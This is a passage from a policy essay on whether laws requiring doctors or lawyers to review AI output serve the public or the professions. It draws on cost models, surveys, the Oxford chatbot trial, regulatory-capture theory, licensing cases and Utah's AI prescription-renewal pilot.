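where *r* is the cost of a review, and *e* and *c* are again the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases and the doctor catches 40 per cent of the errors. She then catches two errors in every 100 cases, at $625 each. If the AI improves until it errs in only 1 per cent of cases, each caught error costs $3,125, because she does the same work and finds less.

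| AI's error rate | Reviews per caught error | Cost with five-minute reviews | Cost with 30-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 | $625 | $3,750 |
| 1 per cent | 250 | $3,125 | $18,750 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,500 | $31,250 | $187,500 |

These figures assume no false corrections, which would make review a worse bargain.

Even the cheapest of these reviews may not be worth it for a routine refill, since most wrong renewals probably do little harm. If the average wrong renewal does $500 of harm, a five-minute review saves more than it costs only if the AI errs in more than 6.25 per cent of cases.

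A cancer diagnosis probably needs a longer review than a refill, but American government agencies have typically valued preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that value, even the most expensive review in the table would be worth its cost if one death were prevented for every 50 errors caught. A law that requires the same review for both is therefore likely to waste money on refills or allow too little time for cancer diagnoses.

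Reviewers' hours also limit how many people a service can reach. At five minutes a case, a doctor working 2,000 hours a year can review 24,000 cases. In a May poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 29 per cent of American adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. That is about 78 million people. Reviewing one question a month from each of them would take 39,000 full-time doctors, or about 4 per cent of the country's practising physicians. Those doctors would have to see fewer patients of their own, and competition for their time would probably push the price above $12.50.

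### Who goes without help now

The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) distributes federal money to organisations that give poor Americans free legal help in civil cases. Its most recent survey of legal needs found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs*. Three-quarters of low-income households had at least one such problem in a year and a fifth had ten or more, according to PSLS's summary of the survey, *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022).

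The LSC publishes these figures to support its funding requests, and some of these problems would not need a lawyer. But its grantees also count the people they turn away. About 3.7 million eligible people ask the grantees for help each year, according to *LSC Requests $2 Billion to Provide Civil Legal Assistance to Low-Income Americans*, and the grantees turn away 49 per cent of them. A family of four earning more than $41,250 does not normally qualify.

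Many people who need a lawyer never look for one. The number of American debt-collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). More than 70 per cent of the defendants lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, which campaigns for free lawyers for tenants, estimates that about 4 per cent of tenants in eviction cases have a lawyer, compared with 83 per cent of landlords.

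New York lets people answer a debt suit by ticking boxes on a form, but one box is for "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. It feared that this would count as unauthorised practice of law, so it asked a federal court to protect the volunteers under the First Amendment. The judge granted an injunction, but as Curl and colleagues recount, an appeals court threw it out because the judge had applied the wrong test. Software could explain the form to any number of defendants, but using it would raise the same legal question.

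Requiring a lawyer to check the software's work would bring back part of the cost that kept these people from hiring lawyers. A 2017 survey cited by Curl and colleagues found that clients paid lawyers an average of $260 an hour, and fees have presumably risen since. At that rate, a 15-minute check of an AI-drafted answer to an eviction suit costs $65. For a single person at the LSC's income limit of $19,950 a year, that is about a sixth of a week's income. She might well pay it to keep her flat, but before the deadline she would have to find a lawyer willing to take a $65 job.

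In medicine, the delay can matter as much as the fee. The staffing company AMN Healthcare found in 2025 that new patients in 15 large American metropolitan areas waited an average of 31 days for an appointment with a doctor. More than 70 million Americans live in places the federal government has designated as short of primary care. A doctor can review AI recommendations from anywhere, which helps patients in remote counties but does not increase the total hours that doctors have.

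### What people use instead

Many people already take their questions to general chatbots. In a poll of 1,343 American adults in early 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these users, 65 per cent named a quick answer as a major reason, 19 per cent the cost of seeing a provider, and 18 per cent the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32 per cent of users with household incomes below $40,000.

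The polls therefore only partly support the idea that chatbots mainly serve people who can't get care. In KFF's later poll, monthly use was about the same at every income level. Still, 19 per cent of a third of all adults is about 16 million people, a large group to whom a price rise could matter.

About 58 per cent of people who asked AI about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a health professional, compared with 42 per cent of those who asked about their mental health. Among uninsured adults, 30 per cent had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. The strictest new state laws are about therapy, so they restrict specialised AI services in the field where users are less likely to see a professional afterwards.

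Some people skip care because of what a chatbot tells them. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14 per cent of recent users of AI for health had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of its advice, based on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Gallup estimates that this amounts to 14 million adults, which looks too high, because only a quarter of adults had ever used AI for health and 14 per cent of that quarter would be about 9 million. The survey also doesn't show how many of the skipped visits were necessary. Eleven per cent of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

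The best survey on chatbot use for legal problems is British. The law-reform charity JUSTICE ran it with academic researchers in the winter of 2025–26 and describes it in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3 per cent had used a chatbot for help with it. These users asked about tenancy deposits, unfair dismissal and faulty goods. One wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff, and another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

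Only 6 per cent of these users relied on the chatbot alone. They used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9 per cent against 44.6 per cent), but this does not show that chatbots replaced solicitors, because people who could not afford a solicitor had more reason to try a chatbot. They were also younger and more likely to have a job than other people with disputes, so chatbots may do less for those who need help most. The survey recruited people online, which probably makes chatbot use look more common than it is.

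### When a safer service sends people to a less safe one

Like Illinois's therapy act, a requirement for a licensed intermediary tends to restrict specialised services more than general chatbots. If the rule raises the price of a specialised service, some of its customers will pay more, some will use a general chatbot instead, and others will do nothing. Professional review can therefore leave the public worse off overall even if it makes the specialised service safer.

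Suppose 1,000 people would use a specialised AI service that gives a bad result in 5 per cent of cases. Without the requirement, 50 of them get a bad result. With it, a professional reviews the service's answers and catches 40 per cent of the errors, which lowers the rate to 3 per cent, but only 600 people pay for the reviewed service. Another 300 ask a general chatbot, which gives a bad result in 10 per cent of cases, and 100 do nothing, which turns out badly in 30 per cent. The total rises to 78 bad results, with 18 among people who use the reviewed service, 30 among those who ask the chatbot and 30 among those who do nothing.

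These numbers are invented, but a regulator would need to know the real ones. If people who leave the service split between the chatbot and no help in the same proportions, the rule does more harm than good once more than one in six users leave. That threshold would be higher with a better reviewer or a worse specialised service. There seems to be no direct estimate of how many people leave an AI service when a state adds review. A state that runs a waiver programme could find out by charging some patients the price of the reviewed service and others the lower price, then asking everyone who didn't buy the service what they did instead.

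The example also assumes that a chatbot is better than nothing, or at least than a web search.

### What happens when the public uses a chatbot

An Oxford-led trial gives the best reason to doubt that assumption. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios, such as one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

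Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. People without a chatbot did about as well as those with one at choosing a course of action, and better at naming a condition, including the most serious ones.

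In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, roughly 26 points less than when they worked alone. One reason is that participants left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The rate fell by about another 34 points in the final answers, because participants left out relevant conditions that the models had named. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to pick the right one without knowing much medicine.

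The models were sometimes inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

OpenAI replied that it had withdrawn the model used in the trial and that its current ones answer health questions much better, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That is surely true, but more medical knowledge would not fix most of the problem, since the models in the trial could already produce the right answers. Newer models might still do better by asking more questions and giving one clear recommendation. The participants were also acting out a script. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than the script contains and has a stronger reason to pay attention, but may also be frightened or confused.

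No published trial seems to have used 2026 models to repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison. The nearest is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment with one of three chatbots. Two followed structured steps, and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and their users more often felt prepared. This suggests that better-designed chatbots can get more of the necessary information from people. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have with a search engine.

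Company tests can miss these failures. Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the patients, a cheap way to test a chatbot, and the simulated patients got better results than the real people. A chatbot's performance with simulated patients only weakly predicted its performance with real people.

Doctors deal with the missing information by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis. The paper also describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised people to seek care within a day or two. When a relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases became less urgent.

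The trial weakens the case for unsupervised chatbots, but it supports having a doctor talk to the patient more than having one approve the chatbot's answer, which is the cheapest form of review. A doctor who only reviews the answer sees the same incomplete message as the chatbot and can't correct a misunderstanding that arises after the patient reads the reply. A doctor who calls the patient can ask for missing details and correct misunderstandings, but a 15-minute call costs $37.50 at the same hourly rate.

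There is even less evidence of this kind in law. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the British justice system, found no study of what happened to people whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Researchers had mostly asked the people operating the AI whether it saved time.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Suing without a lawyer has become much more common in American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Self-represented cases made up about 11 per cent of the total for two decades, but 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found nearly the same increase.

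Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. But the pattern fits that explanation, since the increase came in cases where the main task is to tell a clear story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and not in patent or securities cases. A detector found AI-written text in 1 per cent of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18 per cent in early 2026.

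Courts have more work as a result. By mid-2025, the number of motions, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158 per cent above its earlier average. Opponents' legal costs rise too. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, a lawyer who worked at a Minneapolis defence firm describes longer complaints and more motions, which looked increasingly professional but were still legally unsound. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI concerns the same kind of expense.

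It is less clear whether the people filing these cases gain anything. Levy told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). He and Shah found little change in the quality of the cases. If the success rate has stayed the same while the number of cases has grown, more people are winning than before, but many more are losing, and each losing case costs a defendant money.

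These figures come from federal courts, where self-represented plaintiffs find it hardest to sue. State courts handle more than 90 per cent of American civil cases, usually under simpler rules. They are also where most debt and eviction defendants lose by default. An increase in self-represented plaintiffs in federal court is weak evidence that AI helps those defendants. A fall in default judgments would be much better evidence.

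### Cheaper legal work and the same bill

Curl and colleagues argue that legal help may stay expensive even if AI does the work well. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as keeping a flat or settling a dispute. In a lawsuit, the value of one side's work depends on how it compares with the other side's. If AI makes motions cheaper for both, each side may file more of them.

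A standard economic model of contests shows how this could happen. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on a case. The case is worth *V*, and each unit of work costs *k*. A side that does *x* units against an opponent's *y* can expect to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *kx*.

Extra work stops being worth its cost to a side when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *k*, where *V* is the amount in dispute, *x* is that side's work, *y* is its opponent's, and *k* is the cost of a unit of work. If the sides are equally matched, *x* = *y* and each side's bill, *kx*, is *V*/4. In a $10,000 dispute, each side spends $2,500 whatever a unit of work costs. If AI halves that cost, both sides do twice as much work, pay the same amount as before and have the same chance of winning.

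The history of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, partly fits this pattern. Computers made documents easier to search, but there were soon far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting or handing over too many. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is too limited to show that digital records caused the increase.

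The model's results are more hopeful when the sides start out unequal. If legal work costs a tenant nine times as much as it costs her landlord, she does a ninth as much work as he does and wins 10 per cent of the time. If AI brings her cost down to his, she wins half the time, although each side's spending rises from $900 to $2,500. The model leaves out the merits of the case, which matter a great deal in court. But it suggests that AI can help the weaker side without lowering anyone's bill, and that a review requirement that raises only the tenant's costs would take away some of that help.

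Curl and colleagues also expect human attention to become a bottleneck. They cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Unless the number of judges grows too, people will wait longer for decisions or get hastier ones. Some state courts overwhelmed by debt cases already leave those cases to assistants. Contracts have a similar limit, since a client needs time to understand what she is signing even if software drafted it in seconds.

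None of this justifies requiring a licensed intermediary. Curl and colleagues list the rules on unauthorised practice as the first bottleneck, and mainly argue that relaxing them would not be enough. They also accept that the arms race does not affect work without an opponent, such as estate planning. The lawyer's time may make up most of the price of a simple will, so a review requirement is likely to affect cost most clearly there.

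## Who writes the rules, and whom do they serve?

When a rule requires a lawyer for every simple will, each client pays a modest fee and lawyers gain a good deal of work. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Economists call regulation "captured" when it has come to serve a profession or industry more than the public.

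Suppose a state requires a doctor to approve every prescription renewal that AI prepares. Each approval costs the patient $10, and a million patients renew twice a year. Each patient pays $20 a year, which is hardly worth writing to a legislator about. If 1,000 doctors share the reviews and spend five minutes on each, every doctor earns $20,000 a year for about a month's work, so they have good reason to fund an association that sends someone to every hearing. The rule could pass even if it cost patients $20 million a year and prevented only $5 million in harm.

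Legislators and judges also depend on the profession for facts. If they want to know whether software can safely renew a prescription, they will ask doctors, who know the most about it. The doctors may answer honestly and still favor requiring a doctor, because people who spent ten years in training tend to believe that the training matters.

Carollo and colleagues tested parts of this theory with their records of licensing laws. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The founding of a national association had no detectable direct effect. States were also more likely to regulate an occupation where European immigration had brought in more competitors. Practitioners may have founded some associations because they already expected to win a law,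 so the 20-point rise could overstate the effect of organising itself.

In their model, politicians weigh an association's contributions against the welfare of unorganised voters, so a rule passes more easily if it benefits the public. But the profession can still get such a rule extended beyond the point where it does any good.

### Sincere allies

Protected professions seldom campaign alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the usual coalition as one of "bootleggers and Baptists", two groups that both gained from laws banning Sunday sales of alcohol. The Baptists wanted less drinking, and the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a reason for supporting the laws that they could state in public.

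A similar coalition supports laws on AI therapy. Parents who fear that a chatbot will encourage a suicidal teenager want these laws to protect teenagers. A therapists' association may want them for that reason and also to protect its members' income, and a single therapist can have both motives without knowing which is stronger.

Motives don't tell us whether a rule is good. Doctors who wanted to get rid of midwives supported licensing laws that seem to have saved mothers' lives. Evidence that a profession lobbied for a rule is a reason to examine more closely what the rule does.

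### Who sits on the boards

After a legislature passes a licensing law, a board usually fills in the details. For *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) read the statutes that created all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States. The statutes require 1,515 of the boards (85 per cent) to have a majority of members who are practising licence holders. About 78 per cent of the boards can write rules themselves. Her count leaves out state bar associations, so it understates how far professions govern themselves.

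Professionals have even more control in practice. Allensworth found boards whose public members could not vote and others whose public seats stayed empty. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski 2022) reports that in dozens of states the governor must choose the professional members of some boards from a list that the profession's association draws up.

The case for having professionals on licensing boards is their expertise, since a member of the public cannot easily tell whether a surgeon was careless. But Allensworth told the podcast Freakonomics Radio that boards don't know how to regulate. The state employees who work for them often do, but they have little power. She also resists the word "corruption". At the first hearing she attended, the board members had no personal connection to the doctor before them, but most were physicians and saw him as someone who had started out like themselves.

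### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) involved a board made up mostly of competitors. Six of its eight members were practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and about ten years later salons and kiosks in shopping centres started doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, few warned of harm to customers, and most objected mainly to the low prices.

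State law did not mention whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling non-dentists to stop offering the service or selling the products. Many warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping centres that rented space to the kiosks, and the competitors left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law does not restrict a state's own decisions. The Court ruled, six to three, that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The dissenting justices thought the board was immune because it was a state agency, however badly the legislature had designed it. Allensworth describes a barrage of lawsuits against boards after the ruling, and argues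 that few states supervise their boards closely enough to make them immune.

For AI, the ruling matters most when a board acts on its own, for instance by telling a company in writing that its chatbot is practising medicine. It does not apply to statutes such as Illinois's therapy act, or to a state supreme court's rules for lawyers, because in both cases the state itself is acting.

### Who complains about unlicensed legal help

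For *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, Rhode and Ricca (2014) surveyed officials who enforce bans on unauthorised legal practice in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Lawyers filed at least half of the complaints in 42 per cent of the jurisdictions that answered the question, and clients filed no more than half in about three-quarters.

Eighty-four per cent of the officials considered unauthorised practice a threat to the public, and 78 per cent considered it a threat to lawyers. Yet 69 per cent could not recall a serious injury in the past year. Nearly all who could recall one described immigration fraud, typically against someone without legal status who had paid a large sum and got nothing for it.

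Rhode and Ricca also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years. The judges analysed actual or potential harm from the unlicensed work in only a quarter of the decisions, and considered whether the work met a public need in 11 per cent.

This is stronger evidence that enforcers don't look for harm than that there is none. An official in Missouri told Rhode and Ricca that she did not know how often unlicensed help turned out well or badly. Rhode and Ricca also cite direct evidence on quality, a British study of help with benefits, housing and employment in which non-lawyer advisers generally got better results than lawyers did. The study concluded that specialisation predicted quality better than professional status. Stanford Law School's *Answering the Call for Evidence on Nonlawyer Legal Service Providers* (2026), a newer review of dozens of studies, concludes that non-lawyers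 with special training can give competent legal help in many fields. Rhode and Ricca would license such people and keep strict enforcement for fields like immigration.

More than half of the court decisions arose inside another lawsuit, often because one side accused the other's helper of practising law. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI follows the same pattern, since the insurer brought it rather than the woman who used ChatGPT. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that an Illinois law dating from 1917 specifically bars corporations from providing legal services. The insurer relied instead on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals, so the court may have to decide how broadly that statute applies.

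### LegalZoom

LegalZoom, which sells wills, company papers and other legal documents online, had about two million customers in its first ten years. Nine in ten of those it surveyed said they would recommend it. Satisfied customers may still have defective wills, but the bar associations that opposed the company produced little evidence of defects. Virginia's state bar maintained that LegalZoom was practising law, although its ethics counsel acknowledged to Rhode and Ricca that the bar had been unable to prove any harm from routine document preparation by non-lawyers. In Missouri, a federal judge ruled against LegalZoom in 2011 without discussing any specific injury, and the company settled and stayed in business.

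North Carolina's dispute ended more usefully. LegalZoom brought an antitrust suit against the state bar in 2015, a few months after the dental ruling, and they settled that year. The company agreed to have a lawyer licensed in the state review its blank templates, and to tell customers that the forms didn't replace a lawyer's advice. Lawyers didn't have to read each customer's finished will. Checking a template once costs almost nothing per customer, but it doesn't prevent someone from picking the wrong form. Chatbots would be harder to check this way because their answers don't come from a fixed list.

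Companies that want to sell legal AI face the same uncertainty about which state will object. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit from a research institute at the University of Denver, describes the unauthorised-practice rules as vague and inconsistently enforced. Some enforcers prefer vague rules. A lawyer for the Arkansas committee told Rhode and Ricca that the lack of a definition gave it "leeway".

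### Upsolve's volunteers

Upsolve, the charity that trained volunteers to explain New York's debt-suit form, has so far lost its constitutional case. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the charity's injunction. It held that New York's rules restrict speech without singling out a message, so they had to pass only a mid-level test called intermediate scrutiny. Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. Later that month the US Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

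According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), Kaplan reasoned that an untrained adviser could lose someone a good defence, and that a dishonest one could ignore a conflict of interest or encourage a client to mislead the court. Upsolve may publish its training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defence, but its volunteers may not apply that advice to one person's case without a licence. They could instead qualify for an exemption with two semesters of law school and a place in an approved programme run by lawyers. Kaplan accepted that New York could have chosen a lighter requirement, but held that the choice belonged to the legislature.

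He decided all this without hearing evidence. The lawyer Ilya Shapiro (2026) filed *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* in June, in Upsolve's new appeal to the Second Circuit. He objects that the court sometimes makes a state prove that a restriction on speech is justified and sometimes accepts the state's claim without proof.

Public-interest groups took both sides in the case. Civil legal aid organisations, consumer-law experts and civil rights groups supported New York in the first appeal, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. The NAACP supported Upsolve, as did libertarian groups including the Cato Institute, whose *Upsolve v. James* argues that established lawyers championed unauthorised-practice rules to limit competition. That may be true of the rules'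 origins, but it doesn't explain why legal aid lawyers, who don't charge their clients, would defend the rules.

Upsolve's lawyers point out that New Yorkers already get this kind of advice from barbers, bartenders and chatbots (Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026)). On Kaplan's reasoning, a company could put Upsolve's guide on a website, but using the same guide in a chatbot that tells a particular defendant which box to tick would come much closer to what he said the state may forbid.

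### What doctors and lawyers want from AI rules

In June 2026, delegates to the annual meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA) told the association to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in healthcare. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that these laws would require such tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. Developers would also need data that outsiders could audit, showing that the tools are safe and effective. The delegates asked for a study of whether AI itself could hold some kind of licence.

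The AMA cites safety. According to a report to the meeting, AI systems reason in ways doctors can't inspect and sometimes make things up, and nobody yet knows their long-term effect on patients. In letters to Congress in April, the AMA asked for a ban on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness, citing emotional dependency, misinformation and poor responses to people in crisis (Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026)). It also wants better crisis detection and limits on advertising, neither of which earns doctors money. The AMA opposes letting AI replace physicians in insurers' coverage decisions as well.

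These risks are real, and the trials of chatbots with ordinary users support some of the worry. But the evidence on doctors as reviewers supports the remedy much less, and the AMA's policy does not call for measuring how many errors the directing physician catches.

Washington State's medical commission proposed that doctors keep final authority over AI and take full responsibility for any harm it causes. The AMA praised the call for final authority but objected to full responsibility, arguing that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. A doctor should not be liable for a hidden fault in software her employer made her use. But giving doctors final authority while moving more of the liability to developers weakens the argument that a doctor's signature gives the patient someone to sue.

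*State Member Board Briefs* (2026) reports that the California Medical Association sponsored AB 489, which bars AI from posing as a licensed professional. This sponsorship is easier to defend because, although the law protects the value of doctors' titles, it doesn't create paid review work for them, and patients can still use the software.

Lawyers' organisations have been warier of nonlawyers than of software. A president of the American Bar Association wrote in 2011 that opening legal practice to "unschooled unregulated nonlawyers" would gravely harm clients, since even an uncontested divorce can affect someone's finances for life. In 2020 the association encouraged states to experiment with new ways of providing legal help, but said it was not recommending any change to the rules on unauthorised practice. Its 2023 resolution on AI calls for human authority and oversight over AI systems,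 but does not require the human to be a lawyer.

### AI companies lobby too

Stigler's argument applies equally to the AI companies on the other side. A few firms would gain a great deal from lighter legal duties, while the extra risk to each patient may be too small to notice. Legislators also rely on the companies to explain what the software can do.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and large technology companies lobbied for it. The ban would probably have blocked laws like Nevada's on AI therapy. Anthropic's chief executive opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading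 the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation.

The companies also argue that fifty different sets of rules slow down useful products and are hardest on small firms. The therapy laws partly support this, since the same chatbot may be legal in Utah and illegal in Nevada. But a national rule could be strict or lax, and the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national one.

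A company that wins a waiver can sell a cheap service that its competitors can't, so it may prefer the waiver to a general change in the law. If states began to license AI systems, large companies might likewise welcome expensive tests that smaller ones couldn't afford. They would then be using licensing to limit competition, much as Stigler thought the professions did.

### What critics of licensing may overlook

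In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, Pasquale and Vaheesan reply that critics treat the higher pay of licensed workers as pure waste. They argue that, as unions have declined, a licence has become one of the few things that give workers bargaining power. Better pay may also attract more diligent people, which helps clients. They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers who earn $10,000 a year than with 50 who earn $20,000.

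Pasquale and Vaheesan's second argument is that every market depends on rules the state has made. In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, they compare licences to patents and copyrights, which also restrict competition and raise prices. They argue that a democracy may reasonably want stable jobs as well as cheap services. They think some work needs more regulation, and cite 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care in Virginia. They accept that some licensing rules hurt marginalised groups, and ask critics to examine one occupation at a time.

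The last request is fair, and many of the studies that find little benefit from licensing concern occupations far less risky than medicine. But the deaths in Virginia mean little without the rate in licensed day care, and the hairdressing example leaves out the 50 people who no longer cut hair. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that workers bear most of the cost of licensing, which directly challenges the claim that licensing helps them.

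The argument about bargaining power is stronger for AI in one respect. If software takes over much of a profession's work, someone will decide whether the savings go to its owners, the displaced workers or clients. Requiring a signature gives doctors and lawyers a share of the savings, but patients and tenants pay for it, including those who earn far less than the person signing. A tax on AI companies' profits would be a fairer way to provide that share.

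### Telling protection from self-protection

Since motives are mixed, it is more useful to look at how a rule works. Anyone who reads a rule and knows who pays for it can see four features. Illinois's therapy act and Utah's agreement with Legion Health, the company that renews prescriptions, make a good comparison.

**Does the rule require real review?** Illinois requires a therapist to conduct every therapeutic conversation herself. This rules out rubber-stamping and goes well beyond the signature that would satisfy a profession interested only in fees. But it also reserves all of the work for therapists, so a demanding rule may still serve the profession's interests. In Utah, doctors review Legion's first 250 requests in advance, but the state measures only how often the doctors agree with the software.

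**Does the rule cover equally risky work by people?** Illinois exempts peer support and religious counselling, though an untrained volunteer can also mishandle a suicidal caller. The state could answer that a chatbot talks to millions of people, far more than any volunteer. Utah requires doctors to check the software's first 250 prescription renewals but doesn't require the same check on a colleague's. Those colleagues trained under supervision, so it seems reasonable to ask more of new software at the start.

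The two rules differ most in whether the requirement lapses if evidence shows that the AI is safe. Legion's reviews become less frequent as the software meets its targets. Illinois's act has no such provision, whereas Rhode Island exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The AMA's June policy would require both evidence of safety and a physician's direction, so good evidence would not end the need for the physician.

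In Illinois, licensed therapists collect the fees, and a statement about the law listed their jobs among the things it protects. In Utah, doctors have less and less paid reviewing to do, and Legion benefits from each check it no longer has to arrange. The risk of capture in Utah comes from the company, which has an interest in showing high agreement and finding few errors.

Illinois's act therefore looks like a safety law that also protects therapists from competition. A legislator could test which purpose matters more to its supporters by proposing an exemption for any chatbot that matched licensed therapists in an independent trial. Supporters mainly concerned with safety would argue about the trial's design, while those protecting their income would oppose the exemption however good the trial was.

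## What happened where the human check was relaxed or removed?

Utah's contracts with AI companies set out when a doctor may stop checking the software's prescriptions. So far, there is more data from Utah on how often doctors agree with the software than on patients' health. Two other cases are useful comparisons: software that has screened Americans for diabetic eye disease since 2018, and an English law firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts.

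### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah officials and Doctronic signed the contract for their pilot in October 2025, and Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

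A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can't change the dose. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

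Under the signed contract, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The threshold of 250 originally covered all drugs together. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval.

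That change is an improvement. Under the original rule, doctors could have stopped reviewing blood thinner renewals after seeing hardly any, because the 250 renewals they had to check could have been mostly for blood-pressure tablets and antidepressants. The contract sorts its drugs into about nine classes. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will check around 2,250 renewals before the whole list moves to the next stage.

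A licensed doctor's name stays on every prescription even in the last phase. The Office says this keeps an accountable practitioner behind each order. But under the contract, the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who could otherwise be blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". It also means that most signatures in the last phase would involve no review and little risk to the signer's licence.

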